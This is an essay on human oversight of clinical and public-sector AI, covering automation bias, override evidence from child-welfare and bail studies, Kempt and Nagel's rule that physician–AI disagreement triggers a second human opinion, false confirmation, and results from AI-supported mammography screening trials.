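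Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to a language model and others only their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, those with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%. This difference could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have rejected its good advice, while others may have asked questions that didn't elicit any, and the scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

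A high override rate does not by itself show poor judgement. Heslin (2026), in *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict*, notes that clinicians dismiss a large proportion of automated alerts, such as those about drug interactions. They do so partly because they are tired of alerts and partly because the alert seems irrelevant to the patient. When an alert seems irrelevant, they may well be right to dismiss it. A hospital has to find out how many of the dismissed alerts were correct to judge the overrides.

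### Catching wrong scores in child welfare

Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the agency should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a statistical tool that gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk that a child would have to be removed from home was high enough, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that some of the tool's database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had sometimes seen scores that were too high or too low.

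De-Arteaga and colleagues used this fault to test whether workers followed wrong scores. They analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, up to the end of 2017, and recalculated the scores workers should have seen. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, workers sent almost 60% of reports for investigation, compared with about 30% of the other reports with displayed scores in that range. Workers also sent for investigation 66% of all reports that the tool flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to drop, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake.

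The workers did take the tool into account. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the reports whose correct score was in the highest-risk group, up from 58%. They were less successful at recognising scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from what the tool should have calculated. The correct score could still have been a bad prediction, so the study doesn't show that the workers could predict harm better than a working tool. Later visits by social workers provide some independent support for the workers' decisions. Among investigated reports with displayed scores between 11 and 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, but for only 15% of the rest.

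The workers had an advantage over the bail judges because they often had evidence on their screens that a score was wrong. If the tool had recorded no earlier contact with a family, the worker could still see that contact in the county's database, whose records she had learned to read before scores were introduced. The judges had the harder task of predicting behaviour better than a formula that was working properly. The two studies suggest that people are better at noticing errors in a system's data than at improving on its predictions when the data are correct.

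### What improves overrides

The workers and the better judges benefited from information that the system lacked, but the worse judges also had such information and used it badly. Extra information helps only if it is relevant to the outcome and the person weighs it sensibly. So if a hospital lists when physicians should reconsider PE-TER's advice, the list should name the most important facts the system lacks, such as a recent fall or a drug that another doctor prescribed last week.

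*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested whether physicians do better when they know how far to trust a particular recommendation. 72 physicians trained in using AI assessed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, and a rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. But the ratings were averaged from three other language models, so these physicians had in effect received further AI opinions, and may have become better at spotting errors only because the ratings pointed to them.

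People also need time to check the AI's advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased reliance on decision support. But time alone isn't enough, since the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case and many still accepted bad advice.

Dr Parker could also form her own opinion before she sees PE-TER's output, so that it doesn't steer her attention. The trials with planted errors did not vary the order, so they don't show how much this would help. It also wouldn't prevent her from overriding PE-TER when it is right, because a person who has committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up.

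Feedback should also help, but it is often one-sided. A bail judge finds out when someone she released commits a crime, but not when someone she detained would not have committed one. Dr Parker will hear about a patient who bleeds after she follows PE-TER, but if she withholds the drug and the patient does well, she won't know whether the patient would have done equally well with it. Feedback about only the system's errors may also make things worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make the same mistake repeatedly. Useful feedback would include cases in which the person was wrong to override.

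Explanations of the AI's output have helped less than hoped. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. This isn't surprising, since an explanation of a wrong output gives the reader reasons to believe it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think showing the call workers the data behind each score might have helped them discover the fault. It might also have led them not to look at the original records.

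Holding people accountable has mixed effects. In a Radiological Society of North America press release, Dratsch suggests that users who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to automation bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that supports this. But accountability can also make people choose the decision that is easiest to defend. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, and that pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

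A recommendation can also protect the person who follows it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. She thinks the recommendation may have reduced the judges' liability for mistakes. If she is right, some judges follow an algorithm because it lets them shift the blame, and more training in spotting its errors would not change that.

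### Whether oversight makes flawed systems acceptable

Ben Green's 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues that these policies can do harm. In Green's view, they rest on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, a government agency may adopt a flawed algorithm because someone will be checking it, and the public will be reassured even though the checking won't correct the flaws. Green also says that oversight policies let agencies "shirk accountability for any harms that result", since an agency can point to the person who approved the decision. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) draws on Green's paper in criticising organisations that use the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe.

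The evidence from the bail courts and the mammography studies supports Green's doubts about people's ability to override AI well. His argument also applies when a reviewer reduces errors. Suppose an agency would never use a system with a 20% error rate on its own, but adopts it because a person will review each case. If she is as skilled as the reviewer in the worked example, the error rate is still 12%. Her review has reduced errors, but it has also helped to get a bad system into use. Whether people are better off depends on how many errors the agency made before it had the system.

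De-Arteaga and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the child-welfare data. They argue that when a system develops a fault, people who are free to contradict it can limit the damage, a protection that full automation would have removed.

By this formula, a few well-chosen overrides can help even with a strong system. Suppose the reviewer intervenes only when she has clear evidence against the output, and so corrects 30% of errors instead of 60%, but spoils only 0.5% of correct outputs instead of 5%. If the system is wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000, she corrects 15 errors and adds about 5, so the total falls to about 40. Her overrides now do more good than harm, even though she corrects half as many errors as before. The benefit is greater still if the errors she catches are also the most dangerous ones.

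It is difficult to get people to be this selective. The bail judges presumably also thought they had good reasons to depart from the algorithm. A rule that allows override "when there is clear evidence" does little to restrain someone who thinks an out-of-state address is clear evidence. Successful overrides may also hide a faulty system. The call workers compensated for many wrong scores, but this did not by itself repair the database. A hospital that lets physicians override PE-TER should therefore have someone look for patterns in the overrides, such as a cluster of patients with kidney disease.

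Green's argument is strongest against policies that require human oversight but don't require evidence that it works. The child-welfare study is evidence that oversight worked in one office, where experienced staff could see the original records, but it doesn't justify assuming that oversight works elsewhere. An agency that offers human review as a safeguard should be able to say roughly how many errors its reviewers correct and how many they add.

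### Answerable people who are weak safeguards

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant, and the judge overrides it because he lives in another state. She is answerable for the decision, and she can give her reason, hear the defence lawyer's objection and reconsider. But if her overrides are no better than random, following the algorithm would be safer for defendants and the public. Her reason can still be useful, because someone could check it against the data. The conversation alone may not expose the mistake, since the reason sounds plausible and neither she nor the lawyer may know how little it predicts.

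The mammography results raise a different problem when a radiologist and her AI tool miss the same cancer. She may be able to explain how she read the scan, and a review committee could ask why she didn't recommend a biopsy. But if most competent radiologists would have missed it when using the tool, it is hard to argue that she was careless. A hospital that knows this cannot honestly say it relied on her to catch the tool's errors. Even without knowing which patient would be harmed, it could have foreseen that its radiologists would miss some cancers they would have found without the tool.

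A hospital could investigate this by adding scans with known diagnoses to the normal workload and counting how many of the tool's errors its radiologists correct and how many new ones they add. It would learn more about the group than about any one radiologist. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, 1,000 test scans contain 50 errors, and ten radiologists sharing the scans would see about five each. Angelova and colleagues had the same difficulty with far more data: they could estimate what share of judges did worse than the algorithm, but most of their figures for individual judges were too imprecise to identify which ones. A hospital may therefore have good evidence that its override arrangement is failing, and a duty to change it, without enough evidence to blame any individual radiologist.

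## The case for and against a second human opinion

If a hospital finds that its radiologists miss their AI tool's errors, it could ask a second radiologist to read every scan, but this would take a lot of skilled people's time. Kempt and Nagel propose a less time-consuming arrangement, in which a second physician assesses a case only when the first physician and the AI disagree. They hope to keep most of the benefits of AI while ensuring that someone is responsible for every diagnosis.

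### Where second opinions come from

Kempt and Nagel count an assessment as a second opinion only if the person giving it takes as much care as they would with a first opinion. Patients, physicians and institutions can all ask for one.

Patients usually seek a second opinion to check a diagnosis or a proposed treatment. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* reviews surveys in which between 49% and 81% of cancer patients said they wanted confirmation or reassurance. The second physician may agree with the first, disagree, or find too little evidence for any diagnosis. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, Ploug and Holm (2023) propose giving patients a right to a second opinion when the diagnosis comes from AI.

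Physicians ask for a second opinion when they are unsure of a diagnosis or when a colleague knows more about the disease. These requests are often informal and hard to distinguish from ordinary conversation. Even so, Kempt and Nagel hold that the first physician must share all her evidence, including anything that might count against her.

Some institutions make second opinions compulsory. In German breast-cancer screening, a second expert automatically checks the first one's diagnosis, because doctors often disagree and both missed cancers and false alarms can do serious harm. Hospitals also hold conferences at which several specialists discuss one patient. In the United States, programmes that required a second opinion before approving elective surgery began in the 1970s, according to *Orthopedic surgeons’ and neurologists’ attitudes towards second opinions*.

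A second opinion also spreads responsibility. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel point out that if a second physician's mistake leads the first to abandon a correct diagnosis, we can't reasonably blame the first alone. The law still mostly holds the physician in charge liable. Kempt and Nagel suggest this is a practical compromise that makes it clear who is liable but still lets physicians consult each other.

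### Disagreement between peers

Suppose two physicians examine the same CT scan, and one sees an abnormality but the other doesn't. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are about equally good at judging it. Minds Almost Meeting's *Disagreement and alienation*, a conversation with Berislav Marušić, sets out the two standard views of what peers should do when they disagree. They should either hold firm, because they have reasons for their beliefs, or give both opinions roughly equal weight and become less confident. Kempt and Nagel adopt the equal-weight view for physicians.

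A simple calculation supports them. Suppose that each physician is right on about 90% of scans and that their errors are independent, so an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by the other. Out of 1,000 scans, both will be right on about 810, only the first on about 90, only the second on about 90, and neither on about 10. When they disagree, each is right half the time. A physician who was 90% confident should therefore lower her confidence to 50% when the other disagrees, unless she has some special reason to trust her own judgement on that scan.

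The calculation would be the same if the second opinion came from an AI system that is right 90% of the time, so a lack of accuracy can't be what prevents such a system from being a peer. Kempt and Nagel object that a physician can't settle a disagreement with an AI system by discussing it. Two physicians can ask each other what they saw, and one may persuade the other, or they may agree that they need another scan. The kind of AI system Kempt and Nagel have in mind gives no reasons and does not respond to the physician's (whether language models can do so is a separate matter). Its disagreement should still make her less confident.

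Clinicians and patients don't all see AI the same way. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about melanoma, some clinicians compared an AI second opinion to an expert's, some to a peer's and some to a less expert colleague's. A patient interviewed for *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* said it was not a second opinion at all but "just data", like the reading from a heart monitor.

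Kempt and Nagel argue that when a physician and an AI system disagree, the physician bears the whole burden of justification. Two colleagues who disagree can each expect the other to defend a view, but when the disagreement is with an AI system, only the physician has to. If she adopts its diagnosis, she is relying on something she can't confirm, and if she rejects it, she can't fully explain why it is wrong.

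This slightly overstates her difficulty. She can explain why the scan looks normal to her, which is a reason to reject the output even if she doesn't know what misled the system. Physicians often can't say what misled a colleague either. But she can't tell from her own reasons whether the system detected something she overlooked, whereas a colleague who had spotted something could have pointed to it.

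In Kempt and Nagel's story, a colleague disagrees with a physician and then dies before explaining why. This leaves the physician in much the same position as an AI system does. She has a conclusion that deserves to be taken seriously but nobody to defend it, so it makes sense to ask another physician.

### The rule of disagreement

Under the rule of disagreement, when an autonomous AI system contradicts the diagnosis of the physician in charge, this "shall count as disagreement requiring a second opinion of another physician". Kempt and Nagel call a system autonomous if it can produce a complete diagnosis, rather than only supply extra information or solve part of the problem. The physician must make her own diagnosis before consulting the system.

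Suppose a doctor judges a CT scan to be normal. If the AI system also finds nothing, she can proceed with her diagnosis and treat the system's output as confirming evidence. Nobody needs to explain how the system reached that output, because she already has her own reasons for the diagnosis.

When a physician judges a scan normal but the system reports an abnormality, a second physician has to assess the scan. If he agrees with her, two physicians support the diagnosis and both can explain it to the patient. If he finds the abnormality too, he can show her where it is and why it worries him, giving her reasons to consider that the system did not provide. If he persuades her, she can defend the new diagnosis as her own.

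It is less clear what should happen if he doesn't persuade her. In their shorter article, Kempt and Nagel describe the second physician as breaking the tie, which suggests that the majority wins. In the original paper, the physician in charge still makes the final diagnosis but must justify any departure from a peer's opinion. The original paper's version fits their argument better, because in a majority made up of one physician and the AI system, only the physician can give reasons.

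A hospital would also have to decide what counts as a contradiction, which is easy when the answer is yes or no. But if the physician and the system agree that a patient has cancer but differ by one stage, it is unclear under the rule whether to call a colleague. In their summary of the paper, Kempt and Nagel refer to outputs that "deviate too far" from the first opinion, so they seem to allow small differences.

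Kempt and Nagel accept that the rule has drawbacks. An AI system that takes seconds saves less time if a physician has to make a diagnosis first. The rule is also useless where there are no physicians. In those places they would let laypeople use a suitable system on their own, because the need for care outweighs the worry about responsibility. Elsewhere, whether the rule saves work depends on how often physicians already consult each other. It could remove many second assessments in a screening programme where two experts assess every patient, but it would add some in a clinic where physicians rarely ask for a second opinion.

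Many physicians seem to want someone else's opinion when a physician and an AI disagree. In the survey *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice*, 86 of 162 physicians would request a third opinion if the AI was as accurate as the physician, 72 would favour the physician, and one would favour the AI. Even when the question supposed that the AI was more accurate, 108 of 160 chose a third opinion and 18 chose the AI.

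### Whether agreement needs justifying too

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, argue that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement, whereas the rule treats agreement as unproblematic. Whatever the colleague concludes, a physician who asks for a second opinion should be able to say why she was unsure, why she chose this colleague and what she learned. Two physicians may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons or by coincidence, so they need to compare their reasons to find out whether they really agree. This is also how they check each other's expertise.

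A physician can't compare reasons with an opaque AI system, so she can't tell whether its agreement really confirms her diagnosis. Jongsma and Sand conclude that if disagreement with AI requires another physician, agreement must require one too. But then every case would need two physicians as well as the AI, and diagnosis would take longer than before. They think this may be a good reason to reject the rule.

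The story of the dead colleague can also be used against Kempt and Nagel. Suppose he had agreed with the first physician before he died. He would be just as unable to explain his diagnosis or be responsible for it, yet making her find another colleague would seem excessive. Kempt and Nagel can reply that she already has reasons for her diagnosis and can answer for it without his help, whereas she would need his reasons to adopt a diagnosis she had not reached herself.

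This is a good defence of the rule as a way to keep physicians answerable, but it doesn't show that they are right. To show that, Kempt and Nagel have to rely on errors being more common among disagreements. In a yes-or-no diagnosis, every disagreement contains an error, because one side must be wrong. In the earlier calculation, only 10 of the 820 agreements were errors, or about 1.2%. A hospital with a limited number of physicians therefore has good reason to send them to the disagreements first.

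Jongsma and Sand are therefore right that a physician should be able to say why she treats the AI's output as confirmation, but that doesn't mean she needs a second physician each time. She could say that the system has a good record on scans like this one and that it and physicians rarely misread the same scans. The second reason is essential, and she can't tell whether it is true from the system's accuracy alone.

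### False confirmation

False confirmation occurs when the person and the AI agree and are both wrong. In *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues argue that the dispute between Kempt and Nagel on one side and Jongsma and Sand on the other depends on how common false confirmation is and how much harm it does. Rosenbacke (2025) distinguishes it from two errors that can follow a disagreement, in which a clinician ignores the AI's correct advice or abandons her own correct judgment. Under the rule of disagreement, a second physician is consulted only when the clinician and the AI disagree, so he has a chance to prevent those two errors but not false confirmation.

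Suppose a hospital makes 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses, and the physician and the AI are each wrong in 100. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong in 10 cases, and exactly one of them will be wrong in 180. If they instead share 50 errors, perhaps because poor images mislead both, each will make 50 errors that the other does not, so they will disagree in 100 cases. The table assumes that a second physician decides the disputed cases and is right in 90% of them.

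| | Independent errors | 50 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Disagreements that go to review | 180 | 100 |
| Errors after review | 18 | 10 |
| Shared errors that nobody reviews | 10 | 50 |
| Total errors | 28 | 60 |

The rule reduces errors in both situations, since the physician alone would have made 100. But it leaves more than twice as many errors when 50 are shared, and in most of those cases nobody had a reason to hesitate.

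A hospital could easily misread these figures. If its physicians and its AI disagreed in only 100 cases instead of 180, the staff might take this as a sign that the system was working well, and they would have fewer cases to review. But with the same error rates, fewer disagreements mean more shared errors. If *P* is the number of the physician's errors, *A* the number of the AI's errors and *D* the number of disagreements, the number of shared errors in yes-or-no decisions is

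(*P* + *A* − *D*) / 2

With 100 errors each and 100 disagreements, this gives 50 shared errors. A hospital with good estimates of both error rates can therefore estimate how many shared errors it is missing, without knowing which cases they are.

Agreement should make a physician more confident, but how much more depends on how many errors she and the AI share. When they agree, she is right in almost 99% of cases if their errors are independent, but in about 94% if they share 50 errors. If she wrongly assumes that their errors are independent, she will greatly underestimate the chance that both are wrong. Clinicians seem to find agreement reassuring. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of how AI information affects complex clinical decisions, one participant planned to give a patient fluids first and became more confident in that plan after seeing a prediction that fitted it. Others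 agreed with the AI's information but denied that it had influenced them.

A physician and an AI can make the same error because they rely on the same misleading evidence, or because one influences the other. Kempt and Nagel warn that physicians may look at the AI's diagnosis first and work backwards to a matching one. They suggest a "merely reactive" system that responds only after the physician has made a diagnosis, and they also appeal to professional ethics.

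A reactive system could cause the opposite problem if it can see what the physician wrote. *Clinician input steers frontier AI models toward both accurate and harmful decisions* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) reports that a clinician's input can improve or worsen an AI model's decisions. If the model tends to follow the physician's diagnosis, its agreement is weak evidence that she is right. The hospital should therefore not show the AI her diagnosis.

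Sending the agreements to a second physician as well would not by itself solve the problem. Suppose errors are independent, the second physician reviews all 820 agreements, and he is right in 90% of them. If the majority decides, the first physician and the AI will outvote him whenever he disagrees, and the 10 shared errors will remain. If his opinion is final, the hospital will have 82 errors instead of 10. He can help only if the physicians can work out which of his objections are sound, which requires them to exchange reasons. Jongsma and Sand are right about the value of comparing reasons, but the calculation makes their requirement look even more demanding, because his review would start about 80 disputes over correct diagnoses.

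The hospital could spend less by having experts examine a random sample of the agreements and compare them with later test results. In a sample of 200, it would expect two or three shared errors if errors were independent, and about 11 if 50 of the 1,000 cases were shared errors. It could then send particular kinds of agreement for review, such as apparently normal scans of patients with worrying symptoms.

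False confirmation also weakens the claim that the rule prevents responsibility gaps. If the physician and the AI both miss a tumour, the physician can still give her reasons for the diagnosis she made. But she followed the rule, and Kempt and Nagel say a physician normally has no reason to think she is mistaken when a second opinion confirms her diagnosis. She may therefore have a good excuse, and no second physician saw the case.

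### Whether physicians really exchange reasons

In the title of a commentary on Kempt and Nagel, Lang asks whether physicians requesting a second opinion are "really engaging in a reason-giving dialectic", a discussion in which each side offers reasons and responds to the other's. If they usually aren't, a human second opinion may differ less from an AI's than is assumed in the argument for the rule.

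A general practitioner who sends a dermatologist a picture of a mole may want only an answer, and will probably accept "benign" without asking why. This case doesn't fit the equal-weight view either, because the general practitioner asked someone who knows more than she does. Kempt and Nagel count requests for a colleague's special expertise as second opinions, but they treat disagreements between first and second opinions as disagreements between equals.

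They can reply that they are describing what physicians should do. Also, a dermatologist whom nobody has asked for reasons may still be able to give them. The general practitioner, the patient or a review committee can still ask what made the mole look benign, and a poor answer would be a reason to seek another opinion.

The reply works less well if a hospital turns the rule into a routine. A tired second physician might glance at the scan and tick "agree with first physician". Errors in the table could still fall from 100 to 28, because the calculation depends only on how often he is right. But the patient would not get the exchange of reasons that is supposed to distinguish a second physician from a second AI system. A hospital that adopts the rule for the sake of answerability should therefore require the second physician to record what he saw and discuss any disagreement with the first.

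### Delay, third views and an unanswered AI

The rule concerns diagnosis, but Pozzi and colleagues note that it could extend to treatment, and they test it on Dr Parker's disagreement with PE-TER. Their first objection is that treatment for a pulmonary embolism works only if the patient gets it promptly, so waiting for another physician could harm the patient.

A hospital could set a time limit, after which Dr Parker would decide alone. This exception seems reasonable, since Kempt and Nagel already make one for places without physicians. But the rule would then give her no help in some of the most dangerous cases. A colleague on call would be better, if the hospital can afford it. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* notes that review by a second physician brings in human expertise and knowledge of the context, but uses a lot of resources and may add subjectivity.

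The second physician might also recommend something new, such as a drug that dissolves clots, which would leave three recommendations and no majority. This can't happen with a yes-or-no diagnosis, so it is mainly a problem for extending the rule to treatment. Even there, a third recommendation may show that the choice was more open than Dr Parker thought, though that is little help to a physician who has to act within minutes.

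Pozzi and colleagues' most important objection is that two physicians can exchange reasons and still not resolve the disagreement with the AI. Suppose the second physician agrees with Dr Parker that the patient should have no drug. If the patient asks why PE-TER recommended the full dose, the two physicians may not know. Kempt and Nagel themselves distinguish resolving a disagreement from merely deciding it, and by that distinction the physicians have not resolved their disagreement with PE-TER.

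Kempt and Nagel could answer that the physicians owe a justified decision to the patient and nothing to PE-TER, and that two people can now give reasons for the decision. This is convincing as far as answerability goes. But PE-TER may have been right, and two physicians with similar training may share a mistake, just as a physician and an AI can. Pozzi and colleagues object that the rule seems to assume the second physician will be free of the limits and biases of human judgement.

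The table similarly assumes that the reviewer is right in 90% of disputed cases, but he may be right less often because these cases are probably harder than average. If he is right in 70%, the total rises from 28 errors to 64 when errors are independent, and from 60 to 80 when 50 are shared. If he is right in only half, the total is 100 either way, the same as for the first physician alone.

### What the disagreement is about

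Pozzi and colleagues object to any standard procedure for all disagreements, though they do not reject second opinions altogether. They argue that disagreements have different causes and that both sides may be partly right. They would have Dr Parker first find out whether she and PE-TER differ over the evidence, its weight or the values at stake, and then choose a response.

Dr Parker and PE-TER may have different evidence. PE-TER might rely mainly on the CT scan, while Dr Parker can see how the patient is doing and hear about earlier treatment. If this information can go into the record, she could enter it and run the system again. If it can't, she has a reason to give the output less weight. A second physician would help most by examining the patient, since otherwise he would be missing the same information that PE-TER is.

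They may also have the same evidence, including the old bleeding, but disagree about how dangerous it makes the drug. Pozzi and colleagues argue that there may be no objective baseline for an acceptable risk, because a risk that is too high for a small benefit may be worth taking for a large one. A second physician seems most useful in this kind of disagreement, because he can compare the patient with others he has treated and challenge the importance Dr Parker gives to the bleeding.

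If the disagreement is about values, another medical opinion may not help much. PE-TER may recommend the treatment that best prevents death from a clot, while the patient cares more about avoiding another major bleed. Dr Parker should then explain both risks and ask the patient which matters more. Pozzi and colleagues add that patients want to understand their condition and feel that someone has listened to them. They think that if PE-TER's output matches the physician's diagnosis of a clot but not her choice of treatment, she acquires a duty to be open with the patient and monitor what happens.

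These disagreements can be hard to tell apart when the system is opaque. Dr Parker can usually find out what information PE-TER received, so she can check whether it had the same evidence she did. She may also be able to find out which outcomes its developers trained it to prevent. If they counted deaths but not bleeds, the recommendation reflects a value judgement that she and the patient can question. But if they counted both, she still can't tell whether PE-TER gave the old bleeding enough weight. Pozzi and colleagues' approach therefore reduces the problem of opacity but doesn't remove it.

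Once Dr Parker has some idea of the cause of the disagreement, she can do more than choose between the two opinions. Pozzi and colleagues mention collecting more evidence, repeating a test, changing a dose, choosing a different kind of treatment and referring the patient to another specialist. They also think some disagreements should remain unresolved, because they reflect real uncertainty and may make a physician more careful. Dr Parker still has to act, though, and monitoring without a drug is also a decision. She might choose the short course, accept that PE-TER could be right about the full dose, and watch for signs that the clot is growing.

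Such a decision should be easier to explain to the patient. Dr Parker can say what she and the system disagreed about, why she chose the short course and what would make her change it. The patient can object to any of these reasons, and the objection could still affect the treatment. Under the rule of disagreement, Dr Parker might only have been able to say that a colleague agreed with her.

Dr Parker's decision may be harder to defend before a review committee if the clot grows. The hospital's records will show that PE-TER recommended a higher dose, and she can't point to a second physician or a rule she followed. Pathologists interviewed for *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* distinguished a discrepancy, which is a difference of professional opinion, from an error, which is a failure to meet expected standards. They assumed that only errors would lead to liability,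 but it is uncertain whether courts will draw the same line. Dr Parker would have a stronger case if she had written down before treatment what she thought the disagreement was about, because the committee could then judge her reasons by what she knew at the time.

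## How second opinions perform in practice

The best evidence on second opinions and AI comes from breast-cancer screening, because many programmes already had two radiologists read every mammogram. Three large studies, two in Sweden and one in Germany, have tested different ways of adding AI.

### Double reading and arbitration

In double reading, two radiologists look at the same mammograms separately and judge them normal or suspicious. If both find them normal, the woman gets a letter saying so. If either finds them suspicious, radiologists discuss the case and decide whether to recall her for further tests, such as an ultrasound. At the Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, two radiologists hold this consensus discussion, and they need not be the original readers. In Germany, both original readers and a head radiologist take part. Some programmes instead use arbitration, in which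 another radiologist decides.

Double reading of mammograms resembles Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, except that a suspicious reading leads to a discussion even when both readers agree on it. The case ends without discussion only if both readings are normal, so double reading does not protect against false confirmation when both readers miss a cancer. The closest measure of such misses is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening but before the next one is due. This number also includes cancers that were not visible on the mammogram and grew later.

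Breast screening finds cancer in only about 5 or 6 women per 1,000, so nearly all second readings confirm that a normal scan is normal. Radiologists are scarce, and programmes would like them to spend less time on these second readings.

### MASAI: AI decides who gets a second reader

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial took place at four sites in southwest Sweden. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) compared 53,043 women screened with AI support and 52,872 screened with ordinary double reading. A computer randomly assigned the women to the two groups, and the radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

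The AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations with a score of 10, about 7% of the total, went to two radiologists, and nearly all the others went to one. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to turn on the system's marks around suspicious areas only at the end of each reading, so their readings were not independent of the AI. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists, so that they would recall fewer healthy women with low scores and miss fewer cancers in women with high scores. They call this a "beneficial bias", although the same influence can become automation bias when the score is wrong.

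The radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it (338 and 262 cancers), an increase of 29%. They recalled 1,110 women with AI and 1,027 without, a difference that could be due to chance, and false alarms were almost equal (772 and 765). They made 44% fewer readings with AI. Among the first 80,000 women, the increase in detection had been 20%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have come to trust the system more as follow-up tests confirmed its warnings.

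The latest results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That works out to about 82 and 93 cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did.

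*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, also notes that the 12% difference was not significant. But the panel treats the MASAI results as confirming AI's role in screening, partly because sensitivity (the share of all screening-detected and interval cancers that screening caught) was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Most of this gain comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, because there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the 76 might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and a few might never have caused illness. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, so finding them early may well help, but it will take longer to show how much.

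A radiologist who disagreed with the AI about a woman with a score of 9 or below could normally decide alone, but could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together. The radiologists felt free to disagree. They had instructions to recall women in the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of them. Hernström and colleagues list two possible final decisions, "no suspicion of malignancy" or recall, and mention no requirement to record reasons for either.

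### ScreenTrustCAD: AI as one of the readers

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues tested AI as an independent reader at Sankt Göran in the ScreenTrustCAD study, reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (2023). Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing the others' assessments. If any of the three flagged an examination as suspicious, two radiologists discussed it and could see the AI's score and marks. Because every woman had all three readings, Dembrower and colleagues could calculate what different combinations of readers would have found.

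One radiologist and the AI together found 261 cancers, 4% more than the 250 found by two radiologists. They flagged 21% more examinations but recalls fell by 4% (1,556 against 1,629), because the radiologists in the consensus discussions dismissed most of the AI's flags. Dembrower and colleagues estimate that for every 100,000 women screened, replacing one radiologist would save 100,000 readings and add about 1,560 discussions.

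Subtracting the published totals from each other shows what happened to the examinations on which the AI and the radiologists disagreed.

| Who flagged the examination | Discussed | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,898 | 87 (4.6%) | 19 |
| One or both radiologists, but not the AI | 2,840 | 855 (30%) | 23 |
| AI and at least one radiologist | 1,264 | 774 (61%) | 227 |

The radiologists in the discussions were over six times as likely to recall a woman when only their colleagues had flagged her as when only the AI had. But of the women they recalled, more than one in five flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with about one in 37 flagged only by radiologists. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues similarly report in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* that cancer was more common among recalled women when the AI had flagged the mammogram than when a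 radiologist had.

Dembrower and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were inclined to dismiss an AI flag because they knew that two colleagues had seen nothing wrong. The radiologists were probably right to dismiss most of these flags. A radiologist may also have flagged a woman because of a symptom she had reported, which the AI had no information about. But the high proportion of cancers among the few women they did recall suggests that they dismissed AI flags too readily. Nobody knows how many of the 1,811 women they did not recall had cancer, because those women had no biopsy. Dembrower and colleagues planned to look for interval cancers among them.

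This is a problem for Kempt and Nagel's rule. When a physician and the AI disagree, consulting a second physician corrects an error only if the second physician considers the AI's result fairly. In a programme with one radiologist and the AI, the people discussing a flagged scan would know that only one colleague had cleared it, so they might take the AI's flag more seriously.

The hospital's system stored the first readers' assessments, any tumour measurements, and whether microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits) were present. Dembrower and colleagues do not mention any requirement to record why the two radiologists in a discussion dismissed a flag.

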